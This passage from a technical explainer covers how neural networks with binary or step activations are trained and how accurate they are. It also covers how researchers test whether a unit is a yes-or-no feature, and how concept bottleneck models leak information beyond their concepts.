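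A relaxed unit can still output values between 0 and 1, so its output has to be rounded after training, and this can undo what the network has learned. Suppose the next layer needs the sum of ten units to be 3, and training has set each unit to 0.3. Rounding turns all ten off and makes the sum 0, although turning on any three would have given 3.

Randomness during training discourages this solution. If the ten units output 1 with probability 0.3 each, their sum averages 3 but varies from run to run, which gives an average squared error of 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1. A network in which three units are always on and seven are always off has an error of zero. Training on random binary outputs therefore favors solutions that still work after rounding, for the same reason that noise helped Salakhutdinov and Hinton obtain binary codes.

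### When the invented slope lowers the loss

Errors in the size of the straight-through signal matter more in deep networks, because a lower unit adds up signals from several units above it. Suppose a unit feeds two random units, each through a weight of 1, and these receive signals of 1 and −0.8 from further up. If their logistic slopes are 0.1 and 0.2, the combined signal should be 0.1 − 0.16 = −0.06. Using a slope of 1 for both instead gives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The signal at each upper unit has the right sign, but the sum has the wrong sign, so the lower unit is adjusted in the wrong direction. Bengio and colleagues warned that the right sign is not guaranteed once the signal passes through more hidden layers.

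Yin and colleagues proved that training with a suitable slope reduces the loss in one simple case. Their network has a layer of step units that share one set of weights but receive different parts of the input, and its output is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. The inputs are normally distributed, the targets come from a network of the same form, and the training data are unlimited.

With unlimited data, the average loss has a smooth slope, but backpropagation cannot compute it, as in the earlier example of a single threshold. Yin and colleagues showed that if the substitute slope is that of a rectifier, or of a rectifier capped at 1, the average update never points against the true gradient of the average loss. If the learning rate is small enough and the shared weights do not shrink to zero, the loss falls at every step until training reaches a minimum or a saddle point (a flat spot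 that is a minimum in only some directions). This minimum may be poor, as in ordinary gradient descent.

A slope of 1 everywhere has no such guarantee. The update it gives also tends to point in a useful direction, but it does not shrink to zero near one kind of local minimum, so training can move away and the loss can rise. In the theorem, this is a bad minimum where the hidden weights point in exactly the opposite direction from the correct ones. The update does shrink to zero at the best solution, so the proof alone does not show that a slope of 1 ruins good networks.

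The experiments give stronger evidence of harm. Yin and colleagues trained image classifiers whose weights were ordinary real numbers but whose activations were limited to 4 levels (2 bits) or 16 levels (4 bits). Like a single step, an activation function with a limited number of levels has zero slope almost everywhere, so training also needs a substitute slope. The first row of the table is for handwritten digits, and the others are for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

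| Network and number of levels | Slope 1 everywhere | Rectifier slope | Capped rectifier slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, 4 levels | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| VGG-11, 4 levels | 86.6% | 88.7% | 90.9% |
| ResNet-20, 4 levels | 46.5% | 48.1% | 88.4% |
| ResNet-20, 16 levels | 54.2% | 86.6% | 91.2% |

The choice of slope hardly matters in the shallow LeNet-5, but in the much deeper ResNet-20 it determines whether the classifier is useful or bad. Yin and colleagues also started from the two better ResNet-20 networks with 16 levels and continued training with a slope of 1. The loss rose markedly within 20 epochs, even with a learning rate of only 0.00001, so this slope drove training away from good solutions.

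These results limit what one can conclude from *Breaking the Conventional Forward-Backward Tie in Neural Networks* (Troiano, Gissi and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the exact size of an activation function's slope is largely redundant as long as the gradient keeps its direction. The paper reports that step-function networks train well with simpler or even random substitutes for the slope. But Troiano and colleagues deliberately tested small networks, including LeNet-5, where Yin and colleagues had found that the choice of slope made little difference. In deeper networks, changing the sizes of the slopes can also change the gradient's direction, as in the example with two upper units.

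Walker and colleagues give a reason for choosing one slope over another. They treat the deterministic binary network as an approximation of a noisy one, in which each unit switches on with a probability that rises smoothly with its pre-activation. The slope of this probability curve is then the natural substitute for the slope of the step. The less noise a unit has, the steeper its curve.

They also prove that, in the noisy network, the straight-through estimate is right on average if each unit's probability of switching on is a linear function of its inputs and the loss is linear in the outputs. Real probability curves bend, but a short piece of one is nearly straight, so the bias is small if the pre-activations, measured relative to the noise, stay close to their averages. It also helps if those averages are near zero, where the curve is straightest and steepest.

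Walker and colleagues turned this into a training method. They give each weight a mean and a variance, so the weights supply the noise, and add a penalty that keeps the means from growing too large relative to the variances. Without the penalty, training would tend to reduce the noise, because noise causes mistakes. The probability curves would then approach step functions, and the error signals would vanish.

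Networks that used the average weights in a deterministic forward pass often did better than networks that sampled the noise, although in theory sampling should estimate the gradient more faithfully. Walker and colleagues suggest that the drop in noise outweighs the added bias, but they have no proof.

### Training without a slope through the unit

The perceptron rule can train any step unit that has a target. *Deep Learning as a Mixed Convex-Combinatorial Optimization Problem* (Friesen and Domingos, 2017) proposed choosing targets for the hidden units as well. Once every hidden unit has a target of on or off for every example, training the network splits into a separate problem for each unit. It is difficult to find targets that each unit can learn and that also make the next layer's problem solvable.

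The exclusive-or network has one hidden unit and four examples, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible sets of hidden targets. Eight of them work, including the two in the earlier table. Two fail because they require the hidden unit to compute exclusive-or or its opposite, which no single step unit can do. The other six, such as "always off" or "copy the first input", don't help the output unit. Checking all 16 sets is easy, but a network with 100 hidden units and 1,000 examples would have 2^100,000.

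Friesen and Domingos therefore use a rule of thumb. Starting from the output, they compute how a small change in each hidden activation would affect the loss of the layer above, and set the target to whichever state the derivative indicates would lower that loss. They then adjust each layer slightly towards its targets, using a separate loss for each layer that gives the most weight to the targets with the largest effect on the layer above. The method never uses the derivative of the step function, but with one choice of layer loss, its updates are identical to those of the straight-through estimator with a slope of 1 between −1 and 1. Friesen and Domingos also classify Widrow's Madaline Rule II as a special case that sets one target at a time.

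Ergen, Gulluk and colleagues (2023), in *Globally Optimal Training of Neural Networks with Threshold Activation Functions*, avoid searching over hidden weights. On a fixed training set, a step unit's weights affect the network only through the pattern of zeros and ones the unit produces across the examples. For the four input pairs of exclusive-or, there are 14 possible patterns, one for each logical function a single unit can compute. With one hidden layer, the network's output is a weighted sum of these patterns, so training can list all the patterns and then choose a weight for each. Choosing those weights is a convex problem, so it has no bad local minima. A penalty on the size of the weights leaves most patterns unused, and the best solution needs at most one more hidden unit than there are examples.

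The method finds the lowest possible value of the training loss plus penalty. In Ergen and colleagues' comparison, straight-through training failed to reach that value from any of five starting points. But the list of patterns grows quickly, so the method needs on the order of n^(3r) operations, where n is the number of examples and r is the number of independent directions in the data. For 1,000 examples and 10 directions, that is 10^90 operations. A shortcut makes the number of operations proportional to n if the hidden layer can produce every pattern and has at least n + 2 units, but such a network can fit any labels, including random ones. Several solutions can also share the lowest training loss and differ on new data.

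Evolution strategies only require running the network. They add random changes to all the weights, measure the loss of each altered copy, and shift the weights towards the changes that gave the lowest loss. A related method from 1992, simultaneous perturbation, tests one random change to all the weights and its opposite. Bengio and colleagues cite it as needing much less computation than changing each weight separately, since it takes two runs however many weights there are.

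The changes to a parameter must be large enough to cross a jump in the loss. In the exclusive-or network with step units and a hidden threshold of 2.5, moving the threshold by 0.1 either way leaves the loss at 0.5, so the estimated slope is zero. Moving it by 1 either way gives a loss of 0.5 at 3.5 and 0 at 1.5. The estimated slope is then (0.5 − 0)/2 = 0.25, so gradient descent lowers the threshold towards the correct value.

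The other difficulty is that all the weights change at once, so the estimate for one weight includes the effects of the others. If a million weights have equally large derivatives and each moves up or down by the same amount at random, the noise in the estimate for any one of them is about 1,000 times the derivative. Reducing the noise to the size of the derivative would take about a million pairs of runs, which is no less work than testing the weights one by one. Training can work with much noisier updates than that, but backpropagation with an invented slope gets a usable signal for every weight from a single forward and backward pass.

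### How accurate networks with binary activations are

A unit can have binary weights, binary activations, or both. A unit with weights limited to −1 and 1 can still have a graded output if its activation function is a rectifier, and a step unit has a binary output even if its weights can be any real numbers. Binary weights save memory. Binary activations reduce most multiplications to additions, since each input contributes either its full weight or nothing. If both are binary, the weighted sum is just the number of active inputs with weight 1 minus the number with weight −1.

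Well-known networks from 2016 restricted both weights and activations to −1 and 1. To train the activations, they used a straight-through slope of 1 for inputs between −1 and 1. Because both were restricted, their results do not show how much of the lost accuracy comes from the activations. Friesen and Domingos kept real-valued weights and changed only the activation function. ImageNet, the harder of their two test sets, contains photographs in 1,000 categories.

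| Network and test set | Two levels, straight-through | Two levels, target-setting | A few levels, target-setting | Rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 80.6% | 81.3% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| 8-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 84.6% | 84.9% | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 46.7% | 47.3% | 60.7% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 49.1% | 47.8% | 64.3% | 69.1% |

Each figure is the best test accuracy at any point in training, so all of them somewhat overstate performance. Switching from rectifiers to binary units lowered accuracy by 5 to 6 percentage points in the 4-layer network and about 6 in the 8-layer one, but by 14 in AlexNet and 20 or more in ResNet-18. These results are from the 2010s and do not show the limit of what binary networks can do now.

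The column with a few levels helps explain the loss of accuracy. Staircases block exact gradients as completely as a single step does, yet AlexNet with four levels came within a percentage point of AlexNet with rectifiers. If the missing gradient were the main problem, the staircase should have done about as badly as the step. Much of the loss with binary units therefore seems to come from how little information a single 0 or 1 carries. Training is still part of the problem, because the smooth function whose slope replaces the missing gradient is closer to a staircase with many steps than to a single step. The training method also matters. For ResNet-18 with a few levels, target-setting reached 64.3 per cent and the straight-through estimator only 60.6.

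More recent work has made binary networks easier to train. In 2025, Walker and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 with binary activations to nearly 90 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their noise-based method did not use batch normalization, but it did about as well as a standard surrogate-gradient network that did. When they removed the penalty that maintains the noise, accuracy stayed below 50 per cent. The penalty was not enough to train deep networks without residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

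Walker and colleagues also trained spiking networks. At each time step, a spiking unit keeps a fraction of its previous pre-activation, adds the new input, and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. After outputting 1, it subtracts the threshold from its total. The networks classified hand gestures over 50 time steps and spoken digits over 100, and again matched surrogate-gradient networks with batch normalization. Having many time steps makes training easier because a unit gets a useful error signal if it comes near its threshold at any of them, while a unit in an ordinary binary network has only one chance per example.

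Repetition also makes the unit's output less binary overall. Over 50 time steps, the number of spikes can take 51 values, so later units that add up the spikes can receive a graded quantity. Werbos's argument about volleys of nerve impulses relies on the same point.

In some proposed hardware, the physics of the device makes the output binary and random. Dou, Kumara and colleagues (2026) modelled such units in *Training single-electron and single-photon stochastic physical neural networks*. One unit outputs 1 if a tiny semiconductor trap holds an extra electron and 0 if it does not. In thermal equilibrium, the probability of finding the electron is a logistic function of an energy set by the pre-activation, so the device is a physical version of the random unit in the worked example. They also modelled units that detect or transfer single photons.

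Simulated networks with one hidden layer of such units classified handwritten digits with more than 97 per cent accuracy, using a few trials per layer. The backward pass worked with measured outputs instead of the true probabilities, which might not be available on real hardware. Averaging a few trials makes the output graded again, so four trials can produce 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Handwritten digits are also an easy test, and Bengio and colleagues' binary gates had already exceeded 98 per cent on them in 2013.

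### What "cannot be discrete" gets right and wrong

Gradient descent with exact derivatives cannot train deterministic hidden step units, but the methods above can train units whose output is exactly 0 or 1.

A unit can output 0 or 1 at random, with probabilities that vary smoothly with its weights. The expected loss then has an exact derivative with respect to those weights, which is generally not zero. The score-function estimator gives an unbiased estimate of this derivative, so gradient descent can train the unit even though its output is always exactly 0 or 1.

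Gradient-based training needs a continuous variable to accumulate small changes. In the exclusive-or example, seven updates moved the threshold without changing any output, and the eighth switched the unit on. If the threshold could hold only a few widely spaced values, each of those small updates would have been lost. So methods that train binary weights usually keep a real-valued copy of each weight, apply the updates to the copy, and use its sign when running the network.

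## When a unit can be read as a yes-or-no feature

Researchers often describe a unit in a trained network as a detector, such as one that is on inside quotation marks and off elsewhere. This description combines three claims: the unit's outputs cluster at two values, the rest of the network responds only to which cluster an output is in, and the "on" cluster corresponds to one property a person can describe. One claim can be true of a unit when the others are false, so each needs its own test.

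| Claim | Test |
|---|---|
| The outputs cluster at two values | Plot a histogram of the unit's activations and look for two peaks with little between them |
| The rest of the network uses only the cluster | Replace each activation by one of two fixed values and measure the change in loss |
| "On" means one property | Label the inputs for that property and compute precision and recall |

### How the tests work

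A unit's histogram depends on the inputs. If a unit detects quotation marks, its histogram has only one peak on text that contains none, and if quotation marks are very rare, the second peak may be too small to see.

For the replacement test, a researcher chooses a cut-off, averages the unit's activations on each side of it, and runs the network with the appropriate average in place of each activation. The researcher then compares the resulting loss with the original loss and with the loss when the unit always outputs its overall average. Suppose the original loss is 2.00, using two values raises it to 2.01, and using the overall average raises it to 2.10. The two-valued version then keeps 90 per cent of the unit's contribution, because it raises the loss by 0.01 instead of 0.10. If the overall average raised the loss only to 2.001, the unit would hardly matter on these inputs, and a low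 loss with two values would be little evidence that it is a yes-or-no feature.

Precision is the share of inputs that switch the unit on that have the property, and recall is the share of inputs with the property that switch the unit on. If a unit is on for 200 inputs, 150 inputs have the property, and 120 are in both groups, precision is 60 per cent and recall is 80 per cent. Researchers often combine precision (P) and recall (R) in the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), which is 0.69 in this example.

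### LSTM gates and the quotation cell

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text step by step and stores information in memory cells. Each cell has three logistic gates. At every step, the forget gate scales the old contents, the input gate scales the new contents before the cell adds them, and the output gate controls how much the rest of the network receives.

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. They counted a gate as saturated when its output was below 0.1 or above 0.9. Gates in the second and third layers were often saturated, and the researchers called this regime nearly binary. First-layer gates had much more diffuse outputs. The researchers found this difference in all their models but could not explain it.

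Some forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time. These gates are saturated, but their values form one cluster instead of two, so they do not distinguish between inputs. The 0.9 threshold also groups together gates with very different effects on memory. Over 100 characters, a cell keeps 90 per cent of its contents with a gate of 0.999 but almost nothing with a gate of 0.9. The saturation counts support the clustering claim for the upper layers, but they do not show that differences within a cluster have no effect on the network.

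Karpathy and colleagues also found a memory cell that switched on inside quotation marks. It kept track of quotations about 230 characters long, although training had sent error signals back through only 100 characters. Other cells switched on inside comments or inside the parentheses after an "if". The evidence is passages of text colored by each cell's value. These passages make it plausible that the cells are detectors, but they don't measure precision or recall.

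The same networks had clearly graded cells. One started each line at a high value and slowly decayed until the next line break, so its value indicated the position in the line. Another grew stronger as code became more deeply indented.

### The sentiment unit

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a variant of the LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network learned only to predict the next byte of text, without sentiment labels. Yet a histogram of one unit's final value across a set of film reviews had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all the units.

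Radford and colleagues took this small gap as a sign that the unit held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest re-examined the unit in 2019, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*. The original figures don't show how much the model depends on it. If the other 4,095 units together held the same information, the unit alone would still reach 92.30 per cent, but removing it would barely reduce the model's accuracy. Measuring the dependence requires removing the unit and testing the others.

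Radford and colleagues did show that the unit can influence the output. When they held it at 1 while the model generated text, the model wrote positive reviews, and at −1 it wrote mostly negative ones. Some of the negative samples still contained praise, such as "Great little item." The two extremes therefore have different effects, but the experiment did not test whether the values between them matter. Those values do occur within a review, where the unit followed the sentiment of the passage the model had just read. The histogram covers only the end of each review.

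### Token detectors in language models

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) studied OPT, a family of language models from Meta with up to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses rectifiers, so a unit that is off outputs exactly zero. Voita and colleagues recorded only whether each feed-forward unit's activation was zero, and looked for units that detect particular tokens.

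A unit counted as a detector if no more than five tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its activations, and each of those tokens switched it on at least 95 per cent of the times it occurred. The first condition sets a minimum precision and the second a minimum recall. The largest model had 5,351 detectors, roughly 0.2 per cent of its about 2.4 million feed-forward units. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter, or "school", "schools" and "schooling".

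Other units depended on position instead of content. Ten units in the second layer of the smallest model each switched on in certain ranges of positions, and together these ranges covered the whole length of the text.

These results are good evidence that "on" can mean one property, but they don't show how the network uses the unit. When a unit is on, its layer multiplies a fixed list of numbers by the unit's activation and adds the result to the network's running state, so an activation of 2 has ten times the direct effect of 0.2.

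In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) describe a similar GPT-2 unit that activates approximately if and only if the previous token contains a comma. They compared GPT-2 models trained from five different sets of random starting weights and looked for units that activated on the same inputs in every model. Between 1 and 5 per cent of units met their threshold. Many of these had clear interpretations, so they are a favorable sample for finding yes-or-no features.

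### Histograms with one peak

Most of the remaining GPT-2 units do not have two clusters of pre-activations. Gurnee and colleagues report that the distributions for these units usually had skewness (a measure of lopsidedness) near 0 and kurtosis (a measure of how much extreme values contribute) near 3, as in a normal distribution.

These numbers are incompatible with two tight clusters. A quantity that takes only two values always satisfies

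kurtosis = skewness² + 1,

and every other distribution has a higher kurtosis for the same skewness. If a unit took its higher value on 1 per cent of inputs, the skewness would be 9.8 and the kurtosis 98. With a skewness of 0, the kurtosis would have to be 1. GPT-2 uses GELU, which passes large positive pre-activations on almost unchanged, so a spread-out pre-activation also gives spread-out "on" values. The units that recurred across models had very high skewness and kurtosis. This fits a unit that is rarely on, but it also fits one with a long graded tail.

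In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) found a similar pattern in RoBERTa. Most of the histograms had one peak centered on zero and roughly the shape of a normal or double-exponential distribution. A minority had other shapes, including one with two peaks, neither at zero. The values came from inside attention heads, where each is a weighted average with no activation function applied. Because nothing there flattens large values, these histograms are weak evidence about feed-forward units.

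A graded response can be useful because many properties are graded. Curve detectors, which Gurnee and colleagues list among the known units of image models, respond to curves at particular orientations, and orientation is continuous. Suppose unit A responds most strongly to a curve at 0 degrees and unit B to one at 45 degrees, and each unit's output falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the curve turns 60 degrees away from the orientation that unit responds to most.

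| Orientation of the curve | Output of A | Output of B | A and B with a cut-off of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.25 | on, off |
| 15° | 0.75 | 0.50 | on, on |
| 30° | 0.50 | 0.75 | on, on |
| 45° | 0.25 | 1.00 | off, on |

The two units' exact outputs distinguish all four orientations, but their binarised outputs don't distinguish 15 degrees from 30, or any other two orientations between 9 and 36 degrees. "Detects curves near 0 degrees" is still a fair description of unit A, so a unit can have a single meaning without having outputs that form two clusters.

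### Replacing activations by two values

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) directly tested how a network uses its activations. They trained small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, they removed as much of the model as possible while keeping the task loss at 0.15. They then replaced every remaining activation with a step function that has two output values.

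For each step, they tried cut-offs at a quarter, half and three-quarters of the range of activations. They chose the cut-off that did the least damage and used the average activation on each side of it as the step's starting values. Training then gradually changed each activation from its original graded form into the step.

Gao and colleagues could often binarize a whole task in this way, although the results were very noisy. Binarizing tended to work better in models with more total parameters but the same number of nonzero weights. Some activations were hard to binarize. One took three values, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Others rose steadily through the text, which let attention weight recent tokens more heavily.

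A yes-or-no reading of the circuit for nested lists can miss changes in the strength of a signal. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text, and a later head compares this average with a fixed level, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two. On short lists, an observer might see only "nested" and "not nested". But the average shrinks as the list gets longer, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists. Both this model and ordinary models of similar ability did fail on them.

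Gao and colleagues obtained these results from small, specially trained models with most of their parts removed, using steps adjusted to suit the task. The results show that networks can do some language tasks with two-valued activations, but not how much loss the same treatment would cause in an ordinary language model.

Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied an ordinary model, the smallest GPT-2, but measured predictions instead of the model's loss. He recorded which feed-forward units had an output above 0.1 and used this on-off pattern to predict whether a token would get strongly nonlinear processing in that layer. Predictions from the pattern were 79.2 per cent accurate, and those from the exact activations were 78.8 per cent accurate. The pattern can be computed from the exact activations, so their lower accuracy reflects the limits of the prediction method. The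 exact activations were better at predicting the size of the layer's effect, accounting for 36 per cent of the variation, compared with 22 per cent for the on-off pattern.

Balogh interprets eight units in the last layer as a hard "if/else" switch. Seven are on for most tokens, and the eighth, which he calls an exception handler, tends to be on when they are off. The eighth unit was on for 11.3 per cent of 500,000 tokens, or about 56,500, and one of the seven was also on for 18,259 of those, nearly a third. If the two were independent, the overlap would be about 78 per cent, so the units tend to exclude each other, but not strictly.

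*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) binarises the features of a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a few active features out of a large set. It uses a straight-through estimator to make each feature exactly 0 or 1 from the start of training. Inserting the reconstructed activations into a language model with 135 million parameters raised the model's loss more when the features were binary than when they were graded. The binary features had been free to adapt during training, so the extra loss suggests that the graded values carried useful information.

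*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a different binary design loses no significant information. It measured this by how accurately the autoencoder reproduced activations, but a small error there can still affect a model's predictions. Neither result applies directly to a model's own units, because an autoencoder can replace one graded unit with many binary features.

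### A binary unit with several meanings

An exactly binary unit automatically passes the first two tests, because its histogram has only two values and replacing its outputs with those values changes nothing. It can still be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

Suppose a step unit has two inputs. The first is 1 if a text is about the weather and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if the text contains computer code and 0 otherwise. With weights of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the unit is on for either kind of text. If 50 texts out of 1,000 are about the weather, 150 contain code, and none do both, the label "weather" has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of only 25 per cent. The label "weather or code" scores 100 per cent on both, but only because it lists two properties. A long enough list would fit any unit, so the test is informative only if a person would accept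 the label as one property.

A network can make good use of such units. Add a second step unit that is on for code or for French:

| Text | Weather-or-code unit | Code-or-French unit |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | 1 | 0 |
| Code | 1 | 1 |
| French | 0 | 1 |
| None of these | 0 | 0 |

Suppose one unit turns on for code or weather, and another for code or French. A unit in the next layer can detect code by requiring both to be on, or weather by requiring the first to be on and the second off. Two polysemantic units can therefore distinguish three properties, and n of them can distinguish up to 2^n − 1. This works only if the properties don't occur together. A French weather report would turn both units on, and the next layer would wrongly detect code.

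Forcing features to be binary does not remove this problem in practice either. Quirke and colleagues had a language model write a description of each feature and use it to predict where the feature was active. Binary features got higher average F1 scores than graded ones, but when they weighted each feature by how often it was active, the graded features came out slightly ahead. Some binary features were active very often, one on more than half of all tokens, and these tended to have no clear meaning. No graded feature was active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Quirke and colleagues suggest that information formerly in weak activations had moved into these frequent binary features.

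Many researchers prefer autoencoder features because single units are often polysemantic, but units may still be worth reading, at least in small groups. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 feed-forward units were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement.

### How cut-offs and test sets affect the result

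Precision and recall can only be computed from yes-or-no values, so a researcher has to choose a cut-off to compute them for a graded unit. Network dissection, a 2017 method for labelling units in image models, counts the top 0.5 per cent of a unit's activations as on. This produces a map of zeros and ones however the activations are distributed.

If the activations follow a normal distribution, the cut-off for the top 0.5 per cent of inputs is 2.58 standard deviations above the mean. Another 0.5 per cent of inputs lie within a quarter of a standard deviation below the cut-off, and no gap separates the two groups.

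A high cut-off can also make a loosely related property look like the unit's meaning. Suppose 5 per cent of inputs have some property, and the unit's activations are normally distributed in each group, with a mean of 2 for inputs with the property, a mean of 0 for the others, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The combined histogram has a single peak. The table shows the unit's scores at different cut-offs.

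| Cut-off | Share of inputs "on" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.3% | 22% | 84% | 0.35 |
| 2 | 4.7% | 54% | 50% | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 86% | 16% | 0.27 |
| 3.33 | 0.5% | 92% | 9% | 0.17 |

Someone who looked only at the top 0.5 per cent of inputs would find the property in 92 per cent of them and might call the unit a detector, but with that cut-off the unit would be off for 91 per cent of the inputs that have the property. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) typically chooses the share of "on" inputs separately for each scoring method, using the value that works best on a small set of units. This makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the cut-off then depends on the scoring method and may not match any gap in the unit's outputs.

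Quirke and colleagues report a graded feature whose apparent meaning depends on the cut-off. Activations in the upper 70 per cent of its range occurred inside the documentation strings of Python code, while weaker ones came from unrelated kinds of text. A cut-off between the two would have hidden the weaker activations.

The choice of test inputs can also make a label seem more accurate than it is. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a unit that one method had labelled "horse racing". When researchers generated new contexts, they found that the unit responded to racing in general. If every race in the test set had involved horses, the narrower label would have seemed perfect.

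The description of a rare feature can also seem more accurate than it is, because researchers often test features on equal numbers of active and inactive examples. Suppose a description matches 90 per cent of the texts where a feature is active and 1 per cent of those where it is inactive. On a balanced set, 99 per cent of the matching texts activate the feature. If the feature is active in only one text in 1,000, only 8 per cent of the matching texts do. Quirke and colleagues used 50 active and 50 inactive sequences for each feature. One feature, described as detecting the verb "search" and its variants, got a perfect score, yet one of their own examples contains the word "Search" without activating it.

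Moving the cut-off tests whether a unit's outputs form two clusters. If the gap between the clusters is empty, the share of inputs that count as on stays the same wherever the cut-off falls within it. Balogh tried five cut-offs on his GPT-2 units. The seven units that are usually on exceeded 0.01 on 79 per cent of tokens on average, 0.1 on 75 per cent, 0.5 on 51 per cent and 1.0 on 23 per cent. At every cut-off, the eighth unit still tended to be on when the others were off. But about two-thirds of the seven units' outputs that counted as on at 0.1 were below 1.0, spread across the range in between. These figures are averages over the seven units, and a histogram for each would show whether any of them has a gap.

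## What the exact value of a nearly binary unit still carries

A logistic unit outputs 0.982 at a pre-activation of 4 and 0.998 at 6, so it counts as "on" in both cases. But a later unit can multiply the difference by a large weight, and experiments on several kinds of network show that later layers use differences that an on-off description leaves out. When researchers force outputs to be exactly 0 or 1, some of this information may move to other units.

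### How later weights enlarge small differences

Suppose a second logistic unit receives this output through a weight of 100 and has a bias of −98.2. When the first unit's pre-activation is 4, the weighted input and the bias cancel, so the second unit has a pre-activation of 0 and outputs 0.5. When the first unit's pre-activation rises to 6, its output rises by 0.0155, so the second unit receives 1.55 more and outputs 0.825. Someone who had recorded the first unit as "on" both times could not explain the change.

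Weights of 100 are unusual in networks trained with weight decay, but many small weights can have the same effect. If 1,000 units are "off" at 0.01 and each connects to a later unit with a weight of 0.1, together they add 1.0 to its pre-activation. A constant 1.0 carries no information, since the later unit's bias can cancel it. But if all 1,000 outputs rise and fall together between 0.005 and 0.015, the total varies between 0.5 and 1.5. With no other input, the later unit's output then varies between 0.62 and 0.82. If each output is instead independently 0.005 or 0.015 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the total typically differs from 1.0 by only about 0.016.

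Testing one unit at a time can miss this kind of signal. Replacing one of the 1,000 outputs with its average changes the later unit's pre-activation by at most 0.0005, so each unit would pass the replacement test from the previous section, even though replacing all of them at once would remove the signal.

Numerical precision limits how much information a saturated output can carry. As the first unit's pre-activation rises from 4 to 6, its output takes about 260,000 different values in 32-bit arithmetic but only five in bfloat16.

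### Concept bottleneck models

Extra information in a unit's value is easier to identify when people have decided in advance what the unit should mean. In a concept bottleneck model, one network estimates a set of concepts that people have chosen, such as whether a bird has black wings, and a second network predicts the final label from those estimates. The training data label each concept as present or absent, but the first network usually outputs a probability from a logistic unit. A soft bottleneck passes on this probability, while a hard bottleneck rounds it to 0 or 1. Leakage is information in the concept values that goes beyond the concepts themselves.

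In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) constructed an extreme case. They trained a network to estimate whether each image of a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5, using a dataset with no 4s or 5s and equal numbers of odd and even digits. The right answer was always no, so a hard bottleneck should pass on two zeros for every image. They then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using the first network's unrounded outputs. It reached 69 per cent accuracy, whereas two zeros would have given 50 per cent.

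The first network finished training before the odd-or-even task was introduced, so its training never rewarded it for encoding the answer. Mahinpei and colleagues explain that a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between yes and no, so the probability preserves some of the differences between images. The output for "is this a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images varied most. That direction alone predicts odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy.

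*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the soft concepts ĉ give about the label y when the hard concepts c are already known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where H is the remaining uncertainty in bits. In the digit experiment, the hard concepts leave the full 1 bit of uncertainty about odd or even. Guesses that are right 69 per cent of the time leave at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits must have leaked through two units that were supposed to stay off.

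Squashing the outputs towards 0 and 1 reduces leakage but does not stop it. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues used artificial data with two input features and three mutually exclusive concepts. About 60 per cent of the examples had a positive label.

| What the second network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Concept outputs from logistic units | 89.5% |
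| Concept outputs without an activation function | 95.9% |
| The original features | 99.3% |

The logistic function lowered accuracy by 6.4 percentage points, but accuracy with its outputs was still 15 points higher than with the true concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues conclude that a model's accuracy on the final task is not evidence that the concepts are relevant to that task.

Rounding does not always solve the problem, because a large enough set of yes-or-no answers can also describe an image in detail. For another odd-or-even test, Mahinpei and colleagues defined meaningless concepts by splitting the images along randomly chosen boundaries. With one concept, accuracy was 55.8 per cent for the hard version and 59.2 per cent for the soft version. With 100 concepts, accuracy rose to 78.3 per cent for the hard version and 92.4 per cent for the soft version. The gap might be smaller with more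 varied concepts, because the boundaries' random coefficients were all between 0 and 1. Each concept therefore roughly measured how much ink was in the image, and the hard versions must have overlapped heavily.

In these experiments, leakage was a by-product of learning the concepts. If both networks train together, training on the final task can also produce it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, trained models on two binary concepts and a label that was 1 if either concept was present. With equal weight on the concept loss and the task loss, the output of the first concept's unit already depended on the second concept and the label. When they cut the weight on the concept loss to a hundredth, the unit's output resembled the label more than its own concept.

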